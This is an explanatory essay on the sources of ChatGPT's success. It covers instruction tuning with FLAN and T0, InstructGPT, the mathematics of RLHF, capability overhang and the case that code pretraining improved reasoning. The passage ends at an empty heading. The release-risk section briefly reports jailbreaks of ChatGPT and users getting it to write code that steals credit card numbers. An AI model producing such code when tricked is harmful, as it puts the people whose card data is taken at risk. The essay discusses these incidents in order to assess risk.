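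Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, each plus or minus four points. The more telling comparison is with a GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on contractors' example answers, without reinforcement learning. The FLAN version beat that model about 30% of the time, and the T0 version about 27%. All three had learned by supervised fine-tuning from the same base model, so most of the difference presumably came from the examples. When contractors rated responses to customers' prompts on a seven-point scale, the FLAN and T0 versions, trained on a million benchmark examples, scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a good prompt.

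Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets lack the variety of real users' requests. Classification, the staple of benchmark collections, accounted for 3.5% of customer requests, less than half the share of chat.

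The short answers in the training data can't have helped either. Many of the correct answers in these collections are a single word or a short phrase, such as "no" or "not duplicates", and both the FLAN and T0 teams cut off training answers at 256 tokens, or around 200 words. Training on such answers does little to prepare a model for tasks like writing a cover letter.

OpenAI ran this test itself, and the setup favoured InstructGPT in some ways. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the judges were its contractors, whose work had been used to train InstructGPT. The losing models were OpenAI's reconstructions of FLAN and T0, not the originals. However, OpenAI used its own reward model to choose the best version of each, which should have brought them closer to the contractors' preferences. The result is good evidence about the requests OpenAI received, but weak evidence about which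 model would be better at other tasks, such as sorting documents. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

In a later Google evaluation, human testers preferred Flan-PaLM to PaLM nearly 80% of the time on prompts that called for creativity or complex reasoning, The Decoder reported. This is consistent with OpenAI's test, where the FLAN and T0 versions had also improved on untuned GPT-3. PaLM was likewise an untuned base model, and such a model is much easier to beat than InstructGPT because it often doesn't attempt the task.

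### Whether the industry overlooked the work

The industry was paying attention to FLAN and T0 before ChatGPT's success. Google announced FLAN on its research blog in October 2021, in a post by Bosma and Wei that opened with the problem of how best to "unlock" a language model's knowledge and described tuning as the dessert after the main course of pretraining. OpenAI also used the word "unlock" for InstructGPT three months later. It took the earlier work seriously enough to train two full-sized GPT-3 models on the FLAN and T0 datasets.

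Many other groups were working on the same idea. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 projects between May 2020 and December 2022 that assembled tasks for this kind of training, several of which used models with more than 100 billion parameters. Google expanded from 62 datasets to 473 in about a year and applied the method to a model four times the size of the original FLAN.

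Google did not, however, turn FLAN into a product. Bosma and Wei hoped that it would inspire more research, but mentioned no service that would use it. Wei and colleagues noted that a model with 137 billion parameters was costly to serve. FLAN's base model was the pretrained version of LaMDA, the chat model that Google still had in limited testing when ChatGPT came out. Google thus had two tuned versions of the same base model, one for conversation and one for instructions, and the public could not freely use either. These publications do not explain why, and the decision may have had more to do with cost or caution than with what Google thought of instruction tuning.

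The models Google did release were meant for developers. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Longpre and Roberts (2023) recommended Flan-T5, in Google's announcement of the Flan Collection, as a starting point for training a model for one particular task. Flan-T5 learned new tasks faster than plain T5 and usually ended up more accurate. This helps a company that needs to sort its customers' emails, but the training requires data and programming skills, and ChatGPT's users needed neither.

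In *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, a blog post about a later model, a member of the Flan-T5 team acknowledged that Flan was "primarily trained on academic tasks". Academic researchers had little choice but to use such tasks, because they could not see what paying customers typed into OpenAI's service. Longpre and colleagues left human feedback out of their study partly because so little of that data was public.

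Who introduced instruction tuning first is less clear than some retrospectives suggest. Longpre and Roberts credited FLAN with introducing it and listed InstructGPT among the works that extended it. But OpenAI dates its first instruction-following model to January 2021, eight months before the FLAN paper. Bosma and Wei had claimed only to be the first, to their knowledge, to apply the technique at scale. OpenAI and Google seem to have developed it largely in parallel, with OpenAI drawing on its customers and Google on the research literature.

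### The place of task collections in later post-training

In 2025 and 2026, developers still generally begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks before reinforcement learning. Collections of rewritten benchmarks are now at most one part of that mixture, alongside conversations, code and answers written by other models. In January 2023, Longpre and colleagues wrote that synthetic data and human feedback would probably be added to a foundation of instruction tuning.

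Their experiments also tested what to include in the mixture. They tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on the full collection, then left out one component at a time. Without the reversed tasks, in which the model gets an answer and must write the question, its zero-shot score on MMLU fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Without the step-by-step answers, its score on a set of hard reasoning problems, when asked to reason step by step, fell from 33.9% to 18.2%. Training on prompts with worked examples also improved the model's performance on prompts without them, even when only a tenth of the training data included such examples.

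For most of the T5 models, scores on unfamiliar tasks were still rising when the researchers had used every task in their collection. The gains followed the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. But Longpre and colleagues warned against just adding more tasks, because some sources helped far less than others and performance could level off when too many tasks came from one source.

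## The view that ChatGPT brought out ability its base model already had

Google and OpenAI both used the word "unlock" to describe what tuning does to a language model, which implies that the ability was there before tuning. OpenAI made the claim most fully when it announced InstructGPT in January 2022. As "one way of thinking about this process", it suggested that human feedback had unlocked capabilities that GPT-3 "already had, but were difficult to elicit through prompt engineering alone". It reasoned that tuning had only "a limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" because it took less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining did.

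That wording is tentative, and it is about GPT-3 because ChatGPT was still ten months away. But two people who built ChatGPT made similar remarks after the launch, in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models scored similarly on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more usable and "more readily infers intent".

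In these remarks, Leike and Schulman were comparing ChatGPT with what OpenAI already offered, which included InstructGPT, and not with an untuned model. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said in the same interviews that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model and that OpenAI had tuned them in similar ways. The remarks therefore support a fairly narrow claim, that the last round of tuning added little measurable ability to what earlier rounds had produced. They do not show how much those earlier rounds had added to the base model. Leike also said that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral, so he was not trying to explain its success.

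The fuller argument for the view, which draws on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, is roughly that the ability must have come from pretraining and tuning only made it easy to reach. On this argument, the tuning was too small to teach the model much. The untuned model could already do many of the tasks some of the time, given the right prompt. The tuned model also followed instructions in French and about computer code, which its tuning data barely covered.

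### How much the tuning could have taught

The compute figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 65 or so petaflop/s-days spent on tuning the largest InstructGPT would be enough to pretrain a model with about 3 billion parameters from scratch on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Such a model learns grammar and many facts, so a model can evidently learn a lot with this much compute if the data contain enough to learn.

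The data used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT was too small to teach a model French, medicine and ancient history. A contractor who ranks nine responses picks one of 362,880 possible orders, which conveys about 18 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Even if all 33,000 or so rankings had covered nine responses each, together they would hold less than 80 kilobytes, about as much as 13,000 words of plain text. The contractors' example answers contained more, but if they averaged 500 tokens each, which is probably generous, they came to some 6 million tokens, about one for every 50,000 tokens of pretraining. Reinforcement learning added no human-written answers.

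But a small quantity of data mainly limits how many separate facts a model can learn, and a general procedure can be short. The method of long division fits on a page, and a pupil who learns it can solve a whole class of problems they couldn't solve before. If GPT-3 lacked a procedure like that, a few thousand examples could in principle have taught it. The 2% figure also applies to only one model from 2022, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer spends a much larger share of its budget on post-training.

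### What the untuned model could already do

There is good evidence that GPT-3 had more ability than a casual user would have seen. Adding a well-chosen prefix, without changing the model, recovered about two fifths of InstructGPT's lead in contractors' ratings. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected other examples. In one, the largest GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion parameters and less than 1% for those with fewer than 6 billion. These were all base models, so this ability came with the scale of pretraining, without any training by contractors.

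Ganguli and colleagues also described the video game AI Dungeon, whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to play out fantasy adventures. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which let them use GPT-3's other abilities through the game. The tuning had narrowed what the model did by default without removing those abilities. InstructGPT's tuning had the opposite effect, making existing abilities easier to reach, but both cases fit the view that tuning changes which abilities a user encounters.

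If a base model gives good answers only sometimes, there is no obvious success rate above which it counts as having the ability. Suppose a model answers some request well 5% of the time. Someone who generates 20 answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one good one, and if they can recognise it, they will reasonably say that the model can do the task. If the rate is one in a million, they would need about 700,000 answers for an even chance of a good one, and someone would have to check them, so in practice the model can't do the task.

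OpenAI's description of the capabilities as "difficult to elicit" makes this view harder to test. If a prompt brings out the ability, the model had it, but the model may still have had it if a hundred prompts fail, since the claim was that prompting is hard. No result can count against the claim unless its proponents say how many prompts and samples make a fair search. Worked examples in a prompt cause a related problem, because they give the model information as well as a cue.

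### French and code

Two examples of such ability are InstructGPT's story in French about a frog and its explanation of a program. At most about 3,000 of the 77,000 tuning prompts were in languages other than English, so the model must have learned its French in pretraining, which few people would dispute.

The tuned model also carried out requests in French, although the contractors had taught it almost entirely in English. People who favour elicitation take this as a sign that GPT-3 already had some general notion of a person answering a request, and that tuning made the model act on it more often. That may be right, but a newly taught habit can also carry over to other languages if it is general enough. A bilingual child who learns chess from an English teacher can play it in French, even if the child couldn't play at all before the lessons. The French result therefore doesn't show whether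 tuning brought out the habit or taught it, and it rests on a few hand-picked examples.

### How reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already writes

The mathematics of RLHF gives the view a firmer basis. Take the objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and leave out the term for pretraining text. For a prompt x, let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, and let R(x, y) be that response's reward. Training looks for new probabilities q(y | x) that make this quantity as large as possible:

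$$
J(q) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

The solution takes only a few lines. Define a distribution q* by multiplying each of the starting model's probabilities by exp(R/β) and dividing by a constant Z(x), so that the results add up to 1:

$$
q^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}
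$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β log(q*/p₀) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective makes the starting probabilities cancel, which leaves:

$$
J(q) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)
$$

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is q = q*. In short:

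$$
q(y\mid x) \propto p_0(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}
$$

The ideal result of the training is therefore the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If the starting model gave a response zero probability, the ideal result does too, however much the raters would have liked it.

The effect of training depends heavily on how often the starting model already writes good responses. If all the good responses to a prompt score four points more than all the others, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of a good response by e⁴, or about 55. A model that starts with a good response 5% of the time would see its odds rise from 1:19 to 55:19, which is a rate of about 74%, and it would seem transformed to users. If the starting rate is 0.0001%, the same training raises it to only about 0.005%, or one response in 18,000, and users would notice no change.

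The formula supports this view less well at the setting OpenAI chose. β was 0.02, not 1, and at that value a reward gap of only 0.28 points is enough to raise a one-in-a-million response to even odds. The penalty alone would not have kept such responses rare. Sampling also limits them, because the algorithm learns only from responses the model writes. In 100,000 attempts, a one-in-a-million response has about a 10% chance of appearing at all. If it never appears, the reward model never scores it, and training can make it more likely only indirectly, by rewarding responses that resemble it. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore does mostly amplify what a model already produces, but as much because of limited sampling as because of the penalty.

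For InstructGPT, p₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model, and supervised fine-tuning has no such restriction. It makes whatever the contractors wrote more likely, including text that GPT-3 would almost never have produced. One of ChatGPT's best-known habits may show the two stages working together. Leike told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put in the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but that it was one of the things raters ranked highly. Few web pages before 2022 can have contained that line, so something else, presumably the example conversations in which trainers played the assistant, must first have made such statements common enough for the model to write one, and the rankings then made them ubiquitous.

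Amplifying existing abilities can also produce what looks like a new one. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. The model could sometimes do every one of the steps before the training, but a customer who needed the whole task done could not have used it.

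### Three meanings of overhang

Jack Clark gave this view its best-known phrase, "capabilities overhang", two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, was writing in his newsletter about a list of 137 abilities that language models seemed to acquire quite suddenly as they grew, from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 310*). Jason Wei, who had also worked on FLAN, had compiled the list. Clark concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think". Researchers knew about these abilities only because somebody had built tests for them, and he asked what else the models could do that nobody had thought to test.

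By the end of the year, journalists were using Clark's phrase "capability overhang" to explain ChatGPT, although he had not been writing about tuning or chatbots. They said the ability had existed for some time but the public had lacked a way to use it. That explanation gives much of the credit to access, whereas OpenAI credited the training with unlocking the ability. The phrase fits both explanations, which may be why it spread so easily, but it therefore doesn't help decide between them.

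This use of "overhang" also competes with an older one, which refers to spare hardware. People who worried about sudden progress in AI pointed out that chips might keep getting cheaper for years while researchers still lacked a good enough program to run on them. Whoever found the program could then immediately run it on an enormous scale. ChatGPT resembles this story in that adding something inexpensive made something expensive much more valuable. But the expensive part was a trained model that customers were already using rather than idle hardware.

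Clark has continued to write about undiscovered ability in models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither the company nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do, and that people would find out together over the coming years. He expected the first applications to look comparatively dumb in retrospect. He was still using the phrase in December 2025, when the title of *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025) referred to a "cyber capability overhang".

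Since late 2025, OpenAI has used the term differently, to mean the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them. The company thinks it knows what the models can do and that its customers have fallen behind. Its remedy is therefore to teach people and build better products, while Clark's version calls for more testing.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans has objected that talk of such a gap excuses weak demand. People who have a chatbot but seldom open it may not have learned what it can do, or they may have tried it and found it wasn't much use to them. OpenAI's phrase implies the first explanation. The company could cite its own history in reply, since a technology with a small market in 2021 had an enormous one by early 2023. But it closed that gap by changing the model, the price and the product, not by persuading the public that they were underusing the API, which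 seems to me to support Evans's objection.

Usage figures can't show which explanation is right, because both predict low use. A better test would be to train a random selection of customers and see whether they still use the product more than the others several months later.

### Judging the risks of a release

The view that tuning only brings out what a model can already do may suggest that releasing the tuned version adds no new danger. OpenAI reasoned much like this in 2022. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk" because GPT-3.5 was already public and they believed it was safe enough. Staff and outside groups tried to break ChatGPT before the launch, and Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 also generated all the unwanted outputs they found. Schulman's standard was that ChatGPT should be better than existing models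 on factual accuracy and other safety issues, and in the company's limited evaluations, it seemed a bit better.

Clark's kind of overhang undermines this inference, because it implies that OpenAI did not fully know what GPT-3.5 could do either. Months on the API without a disaster show only that the customers of the time had not found a dangerous ability and used it. Ganguli and colleagues, who included Clark, had warned earlier in 2022 that the creators of a large model may be unaware of most of its capabilities, some of them harmful, even after they finish training it. They found, for instance, that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with very little data for the task, and that larger models did this better. That ability is harmless, but developers won't know about harmful abilities either if they haven't thought to test for them.

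An ability's danger also depends on who can draw it out. A base model that needs an hour of expert prompting to produce something harmful is less of a worry than an assistant that produces it on request, even if both have the same knowledge. Tuning that helps honest users who can't write prompts will also help dishonest ones. According to Heaven, within about three months of the launch people had got ChatGPT to write code that steals credit card numbers. But the training also taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests, which a base model does not reliably do, so it could have either raised or lowered the overall risk.

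OpenAI's staff reported few surprises. Agarwal said many of the problems in the first weeks were jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and that the team had not completely missed them beforehand. She thought ChatGPT's popularity had turned known problems into urgent ones. This is some evidence against the more dramatic versions of the overhang idea, at least for this model, but it covers only three months and comes from people who had an interest in reporting few surprises.

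In testing before release, one success proves that a model has an ability, but a thousand failures on one prompt show only that its success rate on that prompt is probably below 0.3%. If further training multiplied the odds of success by 55, as in the example above, a rate of 0.3% would become 14%. Testers who want to know what other people could get a model to do therefore have to try tuning it as well as prompting it.

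This matters most when outsiders can get a model's parameters. In the same issue in which he discussed GPT-4, Clark described Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made from LLaMA, a model whose parameters had leaked from Facebook. They spent about $500 on sample responses from one of OpenAI's tuned models and about $100 on fine-tuning. In a blind comparison with that OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Clark suspected that it did so well because it was imitating a far more expensive system, so the result is poor evidence of how much ability LLaMA had to begin with. It does show how cheaply a stranger could change a released model's default behavior. A company that keeps its model behind an API can watch for misuse and retrain, as Leike said OpenAI was doing with ChatGPT. Once the parameters are public, the developer can do neither for copies that other people hold.

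## The view that better pretraining did most of the work

In January 2022, OpenAI argued that tuning unlocks abilities that GPT-3, its base model from 2020, already had. But ChatGPT descends from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on computer code as well as text. ChatGPT therefore differs from GPT-3 in both pretraining and tuning.

People who give pretraining most of the credit can accept that tuning added little ability. They disagree with OpenAI's account over whether GPT-3 already had ChatGPT's abilities in 2020 or whether those came with the newer base model. A well-tuned GPT-3 should have come close to ChatGPT in the first case and fallen well short in the second.

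Few people could have made this argument before ChatGPT launched, because OpenAI had not told the public about the new base model. *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, a press story from the day after the launch, described GPT-3.5 as previously unannounced. API customers had been using GPT-3.5 models for months under names like text-davinci-002, but most could not have known that these were no longer versions of GPT-3.

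### From davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo

OpenAI explained the names in its model index for researchers, which it has since taken down. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the index to work out which model was built on which. The table combines that account with dates from *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay by Fu, Peng and Khot (2022). The essay's dates for the two middle models are estimates.

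| Model | Appeared | Built from | Training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (the largest GPT-3) | 2020 | Nothing earlier | Pretraining on text |
| text-davinci-001 | Early 2022 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | April–July 2022 | GPT-3, in some unpublished way | Training on text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | May–June 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning |
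| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Further training for chat |

ChatGPT as launched is not in the table because OpenAI did not offer it through the API at first. It was closely related to text-davinci-003, which came out days earlier. The version developers could later use is gpt-3.5-turbo.

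OpenAI called its supervised method FeedME, for "Feedback Made Easy". Contractors wrote example answers and rated answers that models had written. OpenAI then trained the new model to imitate the example answers and the model-written answers that contractors had rated seven out of seven.

Keeping only top-rated samples works as a filter. Suppose a model writes response y to prompt x with probability p(y | x), and a contractor gives that response the top mark with probability a(x, y). The samples that pass the filter then follow this distribution:

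$$
q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}
$$

If 10% of a model's answers are good, and contractors give the top mark to 40% of the good ones and 2% of the others, then about 69% of the answers that get the top mark are good. A model trained to imitate only those answers will seem much better, even though the first model could already write every one of them. This training does the same kind of reweighting as reinforcement learning, but without a reward model.

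The samples could come from models other than the one OpenAI was tuning. Jan Leike has said they came from a mix of models OpenAI had already trained, and that probably very few came from base models. If some of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior by imitating the samples.

Throughout 2022, many outside researchers assumed that text-davinci-002 was a product of RLHF. OpenAI had said in a note to its InstructGPT announcement that the API versions used the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different training method". The name InstructGPT added to the confusion, because people used it for the research models in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, for text-davinci-001 and for text-davinci-002. Only text-davinci-002 shares ChatGPT's base model, so Liam Fedus must have meant that one when he said that ChatGPT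 and InstructGPT came from the same language model.

How OpenAI made code-davinci-002 is still unclear. OpenAI's index lists it as a base model. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2023)* describes it as the original GPT-3 with further training on code. Fu and colleagues thought it very likely that OpenAI had trained it on text and code and then tuned it on instructions. Ye and colleagues drew the link from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as a dashed line because OpenAI's documents did not explain the difference. If Fu and colleagues are right, part of what looks like better pretraining was early post-training.

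### The case made by Fu, Peng and Khot

In an essay published eleven days after ChatGPT's launch, Yao Fu, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, and his co-authors tried to trace each of ChatGPT's abilities to a stage of training. They attributed fluent writing, knowledge of the world and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt to GPT-3's original pretraining, though they admitted that nobody really understood where the last ability came from. They attributed the ability to follow instructions to instruction tuning.

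Fu and colleagues thought code-davinci-002 already had every important ability. They believed that later tuning unlocked existing abilities and did not "inject new abilities", mostly because the tuning data was orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data. OpenAI had argued much the same. But Fu and colleagues also claimed, as OpenAI had not, that the original GPT-3 lacked the ability to reason in several steps and that this ability came from training on code.

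A comparison of four models made training on code the "number one suspect" for the source of step-by-step reasoning. The original GPT-3, which had neither code training nor tuning, could not usefully work through a problem step by step. Neither could text-davinci-001, which had been tuned but not trained on code. The two models that had been trained on code, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, could both do it.

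Other models provided some supporting evidence. Google's PaLM, whose training data was 5% code, could also reason in steps. In HELM, a large comparison of language models, models trained on code did well at reasoning in ordinary language, including one with only 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues also offered the intuition that a program breaks a task into steps much as a person does when solving a problem.

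Arguing by elimination requires a complete list of possible causes, and this list was incomplete. The new base model also had more recent data and may have had more of it, and any of these differences could have improved its reasoning. The argument became weaker soon after publication, when Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google, pointed out that text-davinci-001 could also reason step by step, only much worse. The essay now includes his correction. An improvement in an ability the older model already had needs a less specific explanation than the appearance of a new one.

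Fu and colleagues called their observations correlations and wrote that there was "still no hard evidence" that code was the cause. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) is less careful and treats the mere fact that GPT-3.5 descends from a code model as evidence that training on code improves reasoning.

Their essay also says that tuning weakened the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They thought text-davinci-002 had become worse at this than its base model, but better at requests without examples. They thought text-davinci-003 had regained some of this ability, and that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of it in exchange for keeping track of a conversation.

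### Testing the untuned base against its descendants

Ye and colleagues checked some of these claims by running the six models in the table above on 21 datasets covering nine types of task, such as judging sentiment, finding names in text and labelling parts of speech. They selected the three best prompts for each dataset and tested them with zero, one or three worked examples.

The next table gives a sample of their results, scored out of 100. In the laptop test, a model judges what a reviewer thinks of a particular feature, such as the battery. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. In CoNLL 2003, it finds the names in a news story, and in WSJ, it identifies the part of speech of words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Ye and colleagues scored several overlapping subsets of most tests. The table gives the first subset for each test except WSJ, where it gives the full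 set.

| Test | Worked examples | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 0 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Laptop reviews | 3 | 83.3 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 90.8 |
| MNLI | 0 | 42.2 | 48.4 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 3 | 48.8 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 0 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 54.7 | 50.5 | 43.4 |
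| CoNLL 2003 | 3 | 35.7 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| WSJ | 0 | No usable answers | 46.5 | 71.0 | 75.0 | No usable answers |
| WSJ | 3 | No usable answers | 85.7 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 77.2 |

The untuned base model often matched or beat the models tuned from it. On laptop reviews, it scored 92.9% without examples, compared with 85.6% for gpt-3.5-turbo. On WSJ, tuning raised the score by about 25 points when the prompt had no examples and lowered it by about 6 when it had three. These results fit the pattern Fu and colleagues described. They also fit the view that tuning elicits abilities the base model already has, because a few examples were enough to get the base model to do the task at least as well as the tuned models.

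The base model's scores are uncertain, however. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, but gpt-3.5-turbo on every item. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the base model's lead on laptop reviews runs from roughly 1 to 14 points. Its six-point lead on MNLI with three examples in the prompt could easily be due to chance. Its scores also varied widely with the prompt's wording, by about 18 points either side of the average on WSJ without examples.

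Automatic scoring put the chat model at a disadvantage too. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, gpt-3.5-turbo matched the reference answer exactly only 28% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 64% with three. Ye and colleagues explained that it tended to answer in complete sentences, which often contained the right answer but did not match the expected phrase. They also suggested that the chat model might be smaller than text-davinci-003. If so, some of its losses came from its size rather than its tuning.

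Their results for the original GPT-3 show why tuning mattered anyway. Without examples, davinci did reasonably well on several datasets, but only when the prompt ended with "Answer". Without that word, it mostly failed to produce an answer. Pretraining had given it some ability to do these tasks, but a user who left out that word would not have seen it.

The most direct evidence for the pretraining view comes from Ye and colleagues' comparison of text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002, though they did not make it to test that view. OpenAI tuned both models with FeedME, but text-davinci-002 had a newer base model. Its score was higher on MNLI with three examples (70.3, up from 48.8) and on CoNLL 2003 without examples (54.7, up from 18.9), but hardly changed on laptop reviews. Tuned GPT-3 was therefore far behind tuned GPT-3.5 on some tasks, as the pretraining view predicts.

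However, OpenAI warned that models trained with the same method might have had different data, because it generally used the best data available at the time. The later model may have had better example answers as well as a better base. All 21 datasets also have fixed answers, so they can't show whether the new base improved the writing and conversation that ChatGPT's users wanted.

### Whether code was responsible

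Researchers can test whether code improves reasoning by pretraining otherwise identical models with different amounts of it. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) did this with models of 374 million parameters in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* In one set of models, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0% and 90% of the text with code. But the models trained on more code were also trained on less English, so in another set they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half the data. They compared this second set with models trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them text. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

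Code helped with some tasks whose answers have a strict form. In one, the model has to turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula that identifies the eater and the thing eaten. In the harder cases, a phrase appears in a position where the model never saw it during training. Each additional ten percentage points of code raised accuracy on a simplified version of these cases by about 1.5 points. The models did not generally get better at closing the brackets in the formulas, so they seem to have learned something about how the parts of a sentence fit together.

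Arithmetic improved too. When the total amount of data was fixed, scores peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of code-davinci-002's data was code. According to Fu and colleagues, the original Codex, OpenAI's first code model, used 159 gigabytes of code, and GPT-3 used 570 gigabytes of text. Combining the two would give a mixture of about 22% code, within the range where Petty and colleagues saw gains in arithmetic.

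But code made the models worse at other things, including general knowledge, turning active sentences into passive ones, and interpreting indirect replies. This happened even when the training data contained just as much English as before. Across the multiple-choice tasks, with total data fixed, the average effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The spread across tasks did change, since the tasks that gained most from code gained more than chance would explain.

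These results support a modest version of Fu and colleagues' guess. Training on code can improve some kinds of reasoning, but it does not improve everything a model does. The experiments could not test the guess directly, because models this small can't do the step-by-step reasoning it was about. Petty and colleagues acknowledged this limit and did not settle how training on code interacts with later tuning.

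*The Magic Correlations (2026)* reports similarly uneven effects from mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code scored higher on science questions and questions about social situations, but lower on reasoning about physical objects. It also warns that findings from small models may not hold for larger ones, a caveat that applies to nearly all the controlled evidence on this question.

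Pretraining data could still have made the difference even if code was not the main ingredient. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added reasoning examples to a trillion-token pretraining run. Before any post-training, the model trained on the best mixture gained 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code over a model trained without such examples. A small, carefully selected set of examples helped much less than a large and varied one. The experiment shows how much the choice of pretraining data can matter, though developers usually save this kind of data for post-training. It provides little evidence about what OpenAI put into its 2022 base model.

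### Comparisons that hold the base fixed

Critics of the pretraining view usually reply that the stronger base model had been on the API for months without attracting the public. By Fu and colleagues' dates, code-davinci-002 was available at least four months before ChatGPT, so a better base was not enough by itself, though it may still have been necessary. The same argument applies to tuning, because text-davinci-002 had both the newer base and supervised tuning by about June and did not attract a mass audience either.

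A better reply is that contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, even though both used the same base model. Code-davinci-002 can't explain that preference because it wasn't part of the experiment.

The available comparisons differ in what they hold fixed:

| Comparison | What changed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Base, tuning and perhaps size | Neither pretraining nor post-training |
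| GPT-3 and the research version of InstructGPT | Tuning only | Post-training |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | Base, and perhaps tuning data | Pretraining, approximately |
| code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning | Post-training, if the base really was untuned |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning, and perhaps other data | Reinforcement learning, approximately |
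| code-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo | All later tuning, and perhaps size | Post-training, if the size was the same |

OpenAI's staff said that ChatGPT was not much more capable than its predecessors, which included models built on the same new base model. Their statements are therefore compatible with a large improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The two sides also rely on different measures. Ouyang and colleagues mainly asked which response people preferred, while Ye and colleagues counted correct answers. Better pretraining could have produced most of the gain in accuracy between 2020 and 2022, and tuning most of the gain in how much people liked the responses.

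To measure directly how much the new base model contributed to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to tune the 2020 GPT-3 on ChatGPT's conversations and rankings, then have people compare the two chatbots blind. It does not appear to have published such a test. Altman recalled that OpenAI had held off on a chatbot until the model was good enough, which suggests that the company expected a chatbot built on the older model to do worse.

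## The view that post-training changed manner more than ability

A more sceptical account of ChatGPT's success is that tuning mainly taught models which format and tone to use, and that people mistook fluent, direct answers for greater ability. Unlike the claim that tuning unlocked hidden abilities, this account implies that checking a tuned model's answers would reveal about as many mistakes as before tuning.

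### A worked example

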